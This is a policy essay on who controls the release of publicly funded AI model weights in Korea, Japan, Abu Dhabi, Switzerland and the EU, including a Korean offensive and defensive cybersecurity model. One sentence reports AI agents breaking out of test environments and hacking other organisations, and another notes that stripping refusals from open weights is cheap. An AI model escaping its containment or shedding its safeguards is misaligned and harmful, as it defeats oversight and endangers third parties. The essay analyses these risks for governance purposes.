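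Naver Cloud failed this test in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Its model handled video and sound with encoders, which turn pictures and audio into numbers a language model can use. Naver had taken these encoders from open models. Their licences caused no difficulty, but the ministry disqualified Naver because it hadn't trained the model from newly initialised weights. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said a team using an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with data it had secured itself.

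So a model can be open without being sovereign, or the reverse. Anyone can download Singapore's recent SEA-LION models, but they would fail the Korean rule because they build on Google's and Alibaba's models. Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK is sovereign but fully closed.

The from-scratch rule also makes closure more effective, which I doubt its designers had in mind when they wrote it.

South Korea is paying for models trained from scratch, which it could either publish under any licence it likes or keep entirely private. Withholding a fine-tuned copy of Qwen would hide only the fine-tuning, because the base model's weights are already public.

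### What the evaluations rewarded

The ministry planned to drop one team every six months. It scores the remaining teams out of 100: 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by outside experts and 25 for user tests. Openness is not a named category. Safety is tested in a set of benchmarks worth 10 points, which also covers mathematics, reasoning and long texts. A team's release policy helped it get into the project, but staying in depended mostly on performance and originality.

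The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver in January. That left three teams, but it wanted four, so it recruited Motif Technologies, which received 768 Nvidia B200 chips, 1.75 billion won for its own datasets and 10 billion won for shared ones, according to Digital Today. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects Upstage, SK Telecom, and LG AI* (2026) reports that the ministry eliminated Motif by a narrow margin in August 2026 and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research.

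Three of the six teams have therefore left the project. The ministry has little control over what they build next, whatever they promised about the models they built with public support. An eliminated company could withhold the weights of its next model while keeping the engineers, the experience and some of the data that the project helped pay for.

### A cybersecurity model with an attacking half

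On 22 July 2026 the ministry opened a separate competition for a model specialised in cybersecurity. Korean media call the goal a "K-Mythos", after an Anthropic model. That model had found software flaws undetected for more than two decades and written code to exploit them (Money Today, *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver*, 2026). According to Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026), fear of losing access to foreign models sped up the effort.

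Korean security companies also complained that their global competitors work with OpenAI and Anthropic and use the newest models to build products and look for flaws, while Korean companies struggle to get the same access. 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, adds that public bodies and some private companies are reluctant to send sensitive security data abroad. A model that Korean organisations could run on their own machines would solve both problems.

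Two consortia applied, led by Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, and the ministry chose Naver Cloud's on 3 September. Naver had lost its place in the sovereign project eight months earlier for not training from scratch, and it is training its new model without any existing checkpoint.

The consortium is building two models of about 700 billion parameters each. Naver's, based on HyperCLOVA X, will concentrate on defence, and LG's, based on its EXAONE series, on attack. According to 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, the attacking model finds a weakness and works out a route through it, the defending model tries to detect and block the attack, and both learn from repeating the exercise. Software called a "harness" runs the process and links the models to each other and to security tools.

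There are good defensive reasons to do this. A company can only tell whether its network would survive an attack by attempting one, and professional testers do this for their clients. But the abilities that will make LG's model useful to its clients would also make it useful to a criminal.

The training data should make both models unusually good at Korean systems. The consortium has gathered about 830 terabytes of raw security data from sources including power and nuclear plant operators, the Financial Security Institute and a telecommunications company. It also wants records of how experienced hackers solved problems, including their failed attempts. Seong Nak-ho, who leads AI development at Naver Cloud, told 장 that this kind of data is hard to find on the internet.

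### What will be released, and to whom

The commitment to publish grew firmer between July and September. In its call, the ministry said only that the project "aims at" open source, like its earlier projects for specialised models (방, 2026, *정부, 보안특화 AI 내년 7월까지 개발*). By late August, the government planned to release the results as open source once development finished (Han, 2026, *Two-Way Race Over 'Proprietary Security AI'… SKT vs. Naver Cloud*). After winning, the consortium said it would release the models for commercial use (Financial News, 2026, *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models*). A week later, Naver specified an Apache 2.0 licence and a July 2027 release date.

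This might not cover LG's attacking model. *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026), which reports the licence and date, refers to "the developed model" in the singular, but it is translated from Korean, which often doesn't mark plurals. Taken together, the announcements suggest that the consortium will release both models, since nobody has announced an exception for LG's. But the consortium could release only Naver's model and still argue that it had kept its word.

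"Open source" could also cover more or less than the weights. Seong describes the product as a security system in which models and tools work together. If the consortium published the weights but kept the harness private, buyers would still need Naver for the finished product, but a skilled attacker could build a substitute. The raw data will almost certainly stay private, given who supplied it, but the models may have memorised parts of it. Someone should check whether either model can reveal details of a power company's defences before it is released.

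The model is intended for South Korean users. The ministry wants to spread it through the domestic security industry, and Naver talks about small companies that can't afford to train their own. But Apache 2.0 can't limit the release to these users, just as an open licence couldn't keep OpenEuroLLM's model in Europe. A North Korean hacking group could download the attacking model as soon as it is released.

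Lee Yong-jun, a professor of hacking and security at Far East University, sees the project's advantage as its fit with Korean conditions, such as attacks by groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia (ZDNet Korea, *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*, 2026). Open release complicates that advantage, because a model with knowledge of how Korean networks are usually defended would also help those groups plan around the defences.

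### Who will check it first

Several organisations will evaluate the models, but none of the announced evaluations is a decision about release.

The ministry's experts chose the winner based on technical ability and experience (30 points), development goals (30) and market potential and wider impact (40). Money Today's account of the criteria doesn't mention misuse. According to Money Today's *Naver Cloud Consortium Wins Government's 'Security-Specialized AI' Project*, an interim evaluation in February 2027 will decide whether the consortium keeps its government chips for another five months. 방 reports that the ministry will judge the results by measures such as whether the team met its goals and how innovative the work is. A more dangerous attacking model would presumably score higher on both measures.

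Universities and the Financial Security Institute are responsible for safety testing, according to 장. The institute and several universities belong to the consortium, so this is closer to self-assessment than to an audit. The consortium also plans to seek checks from outside bodies such as the National Security Research Institute. The security research institute would be much better suited to the job, but the plan doesn't give it a veto.

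The timetable leaves little room for one anyway. 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*, puts field tests in June 2027 and the final evaluation in July, the month Naver plans to publish. If the final tests found something alarming, the consortium would have at most a few weeks to investigate without missing its public deadline.

The public record contains a promise to publish, with no stated condition, but this does not show that South Korea has decided to publish an attacking model whatever it can do. The agreement that the ministry planned to sign in September may include an exception for dangerous results. The security services might also object informally, and a consortium that includes an aerospace and defence company would probably listen.

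A week before the award, 김 (2026), in *[K-미토스③] '국산 보안 AI' 업계 시각은…"오픈소스 공격 탐지·추적 갖춰야*, reported warnings from some people in the Korean industry that attacks using open-source AI were a new threat, and that the project should include ways to detect and trace them. The request is sensible, but it treats misuse as a risk from other people's open models.

### How dangerous is the attacking model likely to be?

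LG's model may not be very dangerous by the standards of July 2027. LG aims for at least 80% of GLM-5.3's performance on the CyberGym test, which probably means a score of about 68%. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and an attacker choosing between the two would normally take that one. By next summer there will probably be better models to download.

Jiran Security, a member of the consortium, has a much higher goal. It told ZDNet Korea that the aim was a model at the level of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's specialised cyber models. Lee Yong-jun doubts that a project starting in September 2026 can catch up with companies that keep improving their models. LG's target suggests that its engineers don't expect to catch up either, at least at first. But 장 gives that target while describing the plans for February, when the models will have about 300 billion parameters, so the final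 versions may well do better.

There are two reasons not to rely on the comparison with GLM-5.3. First, neither CyberGym nor the project's other announced benchmark, ExCyTIn, which tests how well a model investigates attacks, measures how close the model comes to producing a working exploit. Second, this training data might make the model unusually good at attacking Korean infrastructure, which a general benchmark won't detect. A reviewer would have to test for that separately, with help from the companies that supplied the data.

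The consortium could reduce the risk without giving up much by publishing Naver's defending model and limiting LG's attacking model to vetted users. Naver already plans to offer small security companies an API and development tools, so most of them wouldn't need the attacking model's weights. Power stations and other sites cut off from the internet would need them, but the consortium could supply copies by contract. Treating the models differently will get harder after the project ends, when the two companies intend to develop each model to do both jobs.

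### Who is paying for it

The public has a weaker financial claim on these models than on most national models, because the state is supplying about 6% of the chips. The government is lending 256 B200 chips for ten months, which 방 values at 20 to 30 billion won. Naver is contributing 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, and LG another 256 of an older type, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) also reports.

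For a relatively small contribution, the ministry has obtained a promise that two very expensive models will be free for everyone. Naver's executives say they expect new business in return. Security software runs continuously, so companies that use the models will need chips and cloud services, which Naver sells.

The smaller security companies have less to gain from openness. They supply data that took years to collect, and 박 reports calls for clear rules on revenue sharing and on what happens if the new AI competes with their existing products. Under Apache 2.0, foreign competitors could use the result without contributing anything. If these companies hold back their best data, the models will be worse. If they ask for restrictions in exchange for that data, commercial pressure could close the attacking model before any safety reviewer looks at it.

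The government intends to continue with follow-up projects from 2027. Starting with a model that will probably trail the best open ones has an advantage, because the government can see whether publication causes problems and write the next agreement accordingly.

### Japan funds both open and private models

Japan's economy ministry started GENIAC in 2024 to help companies and universities pay for the computing needed to train foundation models. Not every recipient had to release its model weights. Some released them, while others kept their models private and built products on them.

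That policy is reasonable if the aim is to build a domestic AI industry, since a startup that has to give away its only asset may struggle to find investors. The public gets jobs, tax revenue and Japanese products instead of downloadable weights. A supporter of "public money, public code" would say that taxpayers who have already paid for the model then have to pay again to use it.

The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, leads the work on LLM-jp-4, which Liu and colleagues described in October 2026. The group publishes its whole process, including how it prepared the data. The science ministry funds the institute's language-model centre to make generative AI more transparent and reliable, and a secret model would serve that purpose badly. This gives the researchers a strong argument if anyone asks them to stop publishing, although it isn't the same as a clause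 requiring release.

The institute also published an earlier model with 172 billion parameters, which it had developed with GENIAC support. GENIAC also funded private models at companies, which suggests that whether a model is released depends more on the type of recipient than on the source of the money.

### India, Singapore and Taiwan

India supports its developers mainly with subsidised computing through the IndiaAI Mission, and openness seems to vary from project to project. The government has described the models planned by Sarvam and Soket, two of the chosen startups, as open source. This creates an expectation of openness, but later startups can still negotiate different terms.

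AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION for the languages of South-East Asia. Singapore's policy is to publish the weights online so that companies and governments in the region can use them. Because recent versions are built on models from private companies, AI Singapore can't grant users more rights than those companies' licences allow. Building on existing models also limits the risk of releasing the weights, since a version fine-tuned for Thai or Tamil is unlikely to be much better at hacking than the original model.

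Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began TAIDE in 2023 because it wanted a trustworthy model in traditional Chinese that did not depend on services from China. The team adapted Meta's Llama and later Google's Gemma, and released the resulting models under its own terms as well as Meta's and Google's. Releasing the models is again government policy, which the council could change for the next version.

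### Why Abu Dhabi publishes without being told to

In the United Arab Emirates, the government bodies that pay for the models also control the institutes that build them, so there are no grant conditions on release. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, belongs to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. MBZUAI, which makes K2, is a university that the emirate founded and funds. Neither has an outside funder that could require it to release weights or object if it stopped.

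Both institutes explain their openness as a matter of principle, but it also suits Abu Dhabi, which is small and has few domestic customers for a language model. If the weights are free, developers elsewhere try the models, write about them and perhaps apply for jobs. Foreign governments that might hesitate to send their documents to a server in Abu Dhabi can run a downloaded copy in their own countries. An institute with government backing can afford to give up licence fees for this kind of influence.

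The institutes can quickly change how openly they release their models. In 2023 TII dropped the royalty terms from the licence of its Falcon 40B model soon after releasing it. It can become more restrictive just as easily, and Falcon-Emirati, so far announced only on the institute's chat platform, may be an early example of this.

The K2 Horizon release of September 2026 went further towards openness than anything in the Korean project because MBZUAI promised the data and methods as well as the weights. If MBZUAI never released the promised data, training code and checkpoints for the flagship model, it would annoy researchers and damage its reputation, but nobody would have a contract to enforce.

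### The programmes by strength of obligation

The table ranks obligations from firmest to weakest. The order is approximate, particularly in the middle, where governments have announced policies but not published the agreements behind them.

| Programme | What release rests on | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's sovereign models | Project requirement, on terms the teams proposed | Ministry, by agreement with each team |
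| South Korea's cybersecurity models | Ministry's stated plan and the consortium's promise of Apache 2.0 in July 2027 | Ministry and consortium |
| SEA-LION and TAIDE | Government policy, within the base models' licences | The agencies in charge |
| LLM-jp-4 | The group's own policy, supported by the purpose of its funding | National Institute of Informatics |
| IndiaAI Mission | Descriptions of individual projects | Government and each startup |
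| Falcon and K2 | The institutes' choice | The institutes and Abu Dhabi's government |
| GENIAC | No general duty to publish weights | Each grantee |

South Korea's sovereign project is the closest of these to the European terms, though the developers themselves wrote much of the promise to release the weights. The country's frontier programme may not include a similar promise. It funds developers through equity instead of grants and has no release policy yet.

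Teams under stronger obligations do not necessarily publish more. LLM-jp-4 and K2 Horizon are more open, or are planned to be, than models whose developers are under a firmer duty. The strength of the obligation matters more when a developer wants to withhold something. MBZUAI could quietly withhold a dangerous K2 model next year without having to explain why. Naver and LG would have to break a dated promise to a ministry that wants the models widely used and to companies that supplied their data expecting to benefit.

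## Who can decide to withhold the weights

A model's weights stay private until somebody uploads them, so withholding them doesn't always take a formal decision. The research team can delay the upload, and several bodies above the team can tell it to wait. Who has the authority to withhold the weights depends only partly on the funding terms. It also depends on who employs the researchers, who runs the computers and which laws apply.

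| Role | Apertus | EUROPA | South Korea's foundation models | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | EPFL and ETH Zurich | Domyn and partners | Each company's engineers | Technology Innovation Institute (TII) |
| Board | Steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative | Domyn's directors and the consortium | Company directors | TII's leadership |
| Computing host | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) | EuroHPC | Cloud companies running state-funded chips | Amazon, for the 2023 models |
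| Funder | CSCS and ETH Board | EU, Domyn's investors and lenders | Science ministry and shareholders | Advanced Technology Research Council |
| Government | Swiss federal government | Italian government | Science ministry | Abu Dhabi's government |
| Regulator in the EU market | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission | European Commission |

### Apertus

Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the Apertus project, according to CSCS (2026). They could most easily stop a release during "communal red-teaming", in which many testers look for harmful behaviour. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag places this stage just before deployment and says it covers bias, truthfulness, privacy, misinformation and societal risks. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, also lists WMDP, a multiple-choice test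 of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but doesn't give a score at which the team would withhold the model.

So far the team has warned users instead of withholding anything. It published the first version with advice to deploy it only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing", as EPFL put it.

The steering committee could presumably overrule the team, but Jaggi sits on it. The ETH Board supervises both universities and helps fund the project, so it could withdraw its funding. An order not to publish would be harder to justify, because it would conflict with the freedom of research that exempts Apertus from the Swiss publication duty. CSCS could refuse computing time for the next version, but it is part of ETH Zurich, and its director, Thomas Schulthess, advises the project. Swisscom could stop hosting Apertus, but people could still download it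 elsewhere.

None of these bodies is known to have held back a version. Ministers have no established role in the decision because the scientists deliberately kept it away from political institutions. The people involved work closely enough that they could agree on a delay within days, but none of them is specifically responsible for objecting.

### EUROPA

Cineca specifies that under the competition rules "a private-sector entity must lead the project", so Domyn, as the company leading EUROPA, will probably make the first decision on whether to release the weights. The consortium's internal agreement should settle whether its partners, including two Fraunhofer institutes, could veto a release or only leave in protest. Domyn's lenders may have more influence than either institute if their loans set conditions on how the company uses its main assets.

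EuroHPC could suspend Domyn's computing time during training, but it has not announced that it has done so.

The Commission has two roles that could conflict. It chose EUROPA, and its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the project would show "that we can match the best", according to the Commission. It also enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. If EUROPA turned out to be dangerous, the officials restricting it would work for the institution that had promoted it. The Commission would also be blamed for an attack, so these officials wouldn't necessarily be lenient, but an independent tester would be more credible.

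The Italian government might also intervene. Its "golden power" law lets it veto certain transactions involving strategic technology or attach conditions to them, and it has used the law to block foreign takeovers. It is unclear whether publishing a model for free would count as such a transaction.

### South Korea's private developers

In South Korea, the company that trains a model makes the first decision about releasing it. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry considers each team's contribution to the wider industry but does not require them all to use the same licence. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG have each chosen their own.

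The state pays for the chips, but its control is limited because cloud companies install and run them. Under the 2025 programme, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao acquired 13,136 GPUs, including 10,456 for government use, and kept the rest. They manage users' accounts, schedule the training jobs and store the checkpoints. A cloud company could therefore halt a training run, and might hold a copy of weights that the developer wants to keep private. This could create a conflict of interest for Naver, which also builds its own models.

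The ministry has dropped three teams from the project, but not to prevent a dangerous release. The state may gain more influence as a shareholder, depending on its voting rights. Kim reports that the National Growth Fund, a government investment programme, has approved a stake in Upstage.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. However, the act's safety duties for large models start at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Another Korean law requires government approval to export a "national core technology" developed with state research money. It would cover language models only if the government added them to its list of such technologies.

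### Falcon

Abu Dhabi has the shortest decision chain, because a single instruction from the Advanced Technology Research Council could stop a release without any public explanation. The chat-only launch of Falcon-Emirati may be a case of withholding, though TII hasn't described it that way.

TII trained its 2023 models on Amazon's cloud, so its host was an American company. A foreign host can end a service by its own choice or because its government tells it to. Buying the chips reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Chips already installed in Abu Dhabi may keep working while decisions in Washington affect future deliveries, updates and support, as Kim points out about South Korea.

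### What the EU AI Act requires of open models

The AI Act can apply to all four projects, because it covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the "provider", the party with the legal duties. For EUROPA, that would be Domyn.

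The Act's definition of making a model available requires a "commercial activity", and a university might argue that a free upload isn't one. The Apertus team doesn't seem to rely on this argument, since it publishes documentation for the Act.

Developers of most open models have fairly light duties. They must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies building on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act's relief for open-source AI is very limited and that its unclear definitions encourage "openish" systems.

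The exemption also depends on how the developer shares the model. The Commission treats a demand for personal data much like a charge for access, unless the data is used only for security. Users must share an email address and username to access Apertus 1.5. If the Commission found that this data was not used only for security, the Swiss developers would lose the exemption and need an EU representative.

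A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption whatever its licence. Its developer must also test the model against hostile use, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models too.

None of this forbids open release, but a developer has to reduce systemic risks, and the only adequate measure for a hazardous open-weight model may be to withhold its weights. The voluntary Code of Practice is more explicit. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

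### Working out the threshold

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, still has this figure, but the Commission can change it as technology advances.

The guidelines give an approximation for large language models that use all their parameters for every token:

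operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process a token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only part of the network for each token, only the parameters active per token count.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
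|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, first version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Apertus 70B, version 1.5 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Illustration: 400 billion parameters, all active | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Illustration: 400 billion parameters, 40 billion active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware. Apertus's final run took about 6 million GPU hours. If each chip could perform 989 trillion operations per second and ran at 30% of that speed, the total would be about 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The 30% is assumed but plausible, and the result is close to the first estimate.

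The Apertus team could cross the threshold without training a bigger model. It made version 1.5 by training the original 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens, and the Commission counts such additions towards the same model. The total would pass 10^25 at about 24 trillion tokens, so the fourth further update of that size would cross the threshold. Fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data also count, so the real total is somewhat higher than the table shows.

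EUROPA might stay below the threshold despite its size, because the European Commission encouraged mixture-of-experts designs in the competition. A model with 40 billion active parameters would need to train on almost 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, whatever its total size. Such a model could stay below the threshold and still be more capable than a dense model that crossed it, so the number of operations is a rough guide to danger.

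The Act allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, and the developer of a national model that trails the frontier might well succeed. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a powerful model from the classification.

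### What the Commission can stop, and when

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

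It can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Domyn could, for example, promise to keep EUROPA's weights private until it had passed further tests. Such a commitment is the closest thing in current EU law to the temporary hold in the draft grant clause.

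The Commission has not yet restricted or recalled a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), by 6 December the Commission had sent the companies only requests for information and was still assessing their replies.

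The outcome matters for national models because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two companies' internal tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

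If the lawyers who favour a narrow reading are right, the Commission would struggle to act against a model that nobody has released. This is less serious for a model behind an API, because the developer can still shut it off after launch. With open weights, the Commission's clearest powers would begin only when the weights were uploaded, and a recall could then remove the official download page but not the copies. The Commission also couldn't easily pursue people who altered a copy, because it generally treats them as the model's provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less.

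The notification rule helps somewhat. Developers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission would then hear about a large model months before its release and could discuss it with the developer, but it might not hear about a smaller one.

### Research, national security and developers outside the EU

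The Act separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). Apertus probably doesn't qualify, because a canton uses it to translate documents and Swisscom sells access to it.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general model that companies and schools can download has other uses, so a government couldn't avoid the Act just by calling it a strategic asset. But the Act doesn't affect member states' national security powers, so Italy could still try to stop Domyn from publishing the weights on national security grounds. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which doesn't fall under the exception, so a court might have to decide which of the two a model that can hack threatens.

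A developer outside the EU can avoid most of these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider. Enforcement against foreign developers is also uncertain. ETH Zurich works closely with European partners and would probably comply with a recall. TII could ignore a fine more easily if it had few assets in Europe.

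### Export control before and after publication

The United States used export-control law against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Export controls work much better before publication than after. The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't cover "published" technology and software, which includes material posted on a public website without restrictions on further distribution, though there are exceptions, notably for some encryption software. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation similarly exempts technology and software in the public domain from the controls on its main list. Switzerland and South Korea belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, and its lists contain the same kind of exemption.

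Without these exemptions, researchers might need a licence for ordinary scientific papers. A licence requirement also achieves little once foreigners can download the technology.

A closed model has no such protection. Its weights are on a limited number of servers, the developer knows who has access, and the government can require a licence for each transfer abroad. If Anthropic had already published the weights of Mythos 5, the regulations probably would not have covered them, and foreign copies would have kept working either way.

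The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most heavily trained closed models but not published ones. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and Kim reports that by July 2026 officials no longer planned to replace it.

A restrictive licence may weaken a model's protection from government control. If the licence bars users from sharing the weights, or if only approved people can get them, the model may not count as published. A developer that restricts a model for safety reasons could therefore make it easier for a government to control.

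Before the upload, developers can rely on research exemptions. US law exempts "fundamental research" intended for publication, and EU law exempts "basic scientific research". These would help ETH Zurich more than Domyn, though even a university might struggle to describe a finished product as basic research. A member state can also, for reasons of public security, require authorisation for items that aren't on the EU list. The public-domain exemption is part of that list, so it might not limit such a requirement.

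A government that wants to use export control should therefore act before the developer uploads the weights, but a developer that expects an order has a reason to publish early.

### Many could withhold a model, but few would have to

Almost any of these bodies could delay or prevent a release before the upload, but very few would be required to. If a Swiss or Korean team trained a model with hazardous capability using fewer than 10^25 operations, neither the AI Act's systemic-risk rules nor the Korean act's safety duties would apply automatically. The Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk, but only if it knew the model existed. EUROPA's terms require open weights, so Domyn would need a reason to withhold them.

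The consequences of breaking a promise of openness depend on the project. If the Apertus researchers withheld a version, they would lose credibility with their colleagues, and users such as Ticino and Bajour would have to keep using an ageing model. The team advises everyone to download new weights every six months, partly because it handles requests to delete personal data by correcting the training data for later versions. Domyn could face a claim for compensation and lose future computing time. A Korean company could lose the ministry's support, while smaller firms that had planned products around its model would lose their investment. TII would mainly disappoint outside developers, who have no contract with it.

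A developer that releases a hazardous model may bear little of the harm, because the victims of an attack are usually strangers and investigators may never find out which model the attacker used. Researchers and companies therefore have a personal reason to publish when the evidence is unclear. Ministers are more likely to prefer delay, because voters will blame them for an attack on a hospital but hardly notice a postponed release. In most of these projects, though, developers don't have to show a minister the test results before releasing the weights.

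## Gated downloads and restrictive licences

Gated downloads and restrictive licences are two options between publishing a model for everyone and keeping it on the developer's own servers. A developer can require people to apply or identify themselves before they get the weights, or let anyone download them under a licence that limits what they may do with them. Publicly funded and state-backed developers have tried both, sometimes on the same model, and most of their restrictions had little to do with dangerous uses.

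### Restrictions meant to prevent misuse

BLOOM, released in July 2022, is the earliest large example. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers led by Hugging Face, trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download the model, but its licence restricted how they could use it. The licence was one of the first "responsible AI licences" (RAIL), which allow free and commercial use but forbid certain harmful uses. BLOOM's lists 13, including exploiting minors, giving medical advice and publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model, altered or not, has to pass on the same restrictions.

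BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it had no way to do this for copies on other people's computers.

Sweden's GPT-SW3 was first released under a licence and only to approved applicants. *GPT-SW3 Pre-release* (Gillblad, 2023) explained that people might use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information from their training data. Applicants therefore had to promise not to cause harm and to share what they learned. WASP, a Swedish research programme that helped develop the models, wrote in *Pre release of GPT-SW3* that staff approved each applicant by hand and that the early release was meant for people working on language technology in the Nordic countries.

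Downloads remained gated for almost ten months. Sahlgren wrote that the team decided to open the models after collecting feedback from these first users, but did not describe the feedback. The file history in AI Sweden's *gpt-sw3-356m* (2023) shows that the team replaced the original licence, a modified RAIL, the day before the open release.

The new licence (AI Sweden, 2023) lets anyone in the world use, alter and share the models, and sell products based on them, without paying, as long as commercial users credit the developers. But users also have to follow a separate use policy, which the licensor, Lindholmen Science Park, can change. If users break the rules, Lindholmen can end their licence, and they must then delete every copy. It can also end the licence of a user who has followed the rules if it considers this necessary for safety.

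The power to revoke the licence conflicts with the sovereignty argument for open weights. A Swedish municipality that built a service on GPT-SW3 would keep its copy of the model but could lose the right to use it. The municipality would presumably comply, but a criminal would not. Apache 2.0, by contrast, is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms.

At least one of the Swedish models is gated again. By July 2026, AI Sweden limited access to *gpt-sw3-1.3b-instruct* to people at European universities and research organisations, for research only. Staff handled requests once a week, with a break from early July to mid-August. These terms are narrower than the 2023 licence, which is open to businesses, and contradict AI Sweden's project page, which still lists the models as available to any company or individual.

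AI Sweden gives no reason for the new gate, but it can hardly be concern about dangerous capabilities. The model scored 26% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%. The gate can also do little about earlier copies, since the 2023 licence allowed people to share them.

### Restrictions meant to bring in money

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence that required businesses to pay a royalty, normally 10%, on annual revenue above $1 million from the model. Within about a week, the institute dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0.

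The institute became more restrictive again that September, when it released the much larger Falcon 180B under its own terms. Businesses could build the model into their products for free but needed separate permission to sell hosted access to it. The licence also included an acceptable use policy that TII could update. TII has continued to release its main models, including Falcon-H1R 7B in 2026, under its own licence with a use policy.

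Three companies in the same South Korean state programme chose three different licences. Kim compared the terms in July 2026. Solar Open 2 is Upstage's model.

| Model | Developer | Using it in a business | Distributing an altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | Allowed | Allowed under Apache 2.0, with its standard notices |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | Allowed | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Solar" and the distributor displays "Built with Solar" |
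| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | Allowed | Commercial distribution needs a separate agreement with LG; the new name must begin with "K-EXAONE" |

Suppose a small Korean company wants to fine-tune one of these models on medical text and sell the result to hospitals, which will run it on their own machines to protect patients' records. It can do this with A.X K1 without asking anyone, but with Solar Open 2 it has to advertise Upstage, and with K-EXAONE it has to negotiate with LG, which might want to sell to the same hospitals. A hospital that fine-tuned a model itself for internal use would need no agreement, but few hospitals have the staff.

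Kim considers all three approaches legitimate because training is expensive and a larger company could otherwise earn more from a free model than its developer does. That reasoning is fair to LG, but the ministry said it wanted other Korean businesses to build on the models, and LG's condition applies to the businesses that would do so by supplying adapted weights.

The differences between these licences are unrelated to misuse. LG will let a company distribute K-EXAONE if the two agree on terms, and Upstage's naming rule would not hinder someone planning an attack.

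### Restrictions meant to protect other people's rights

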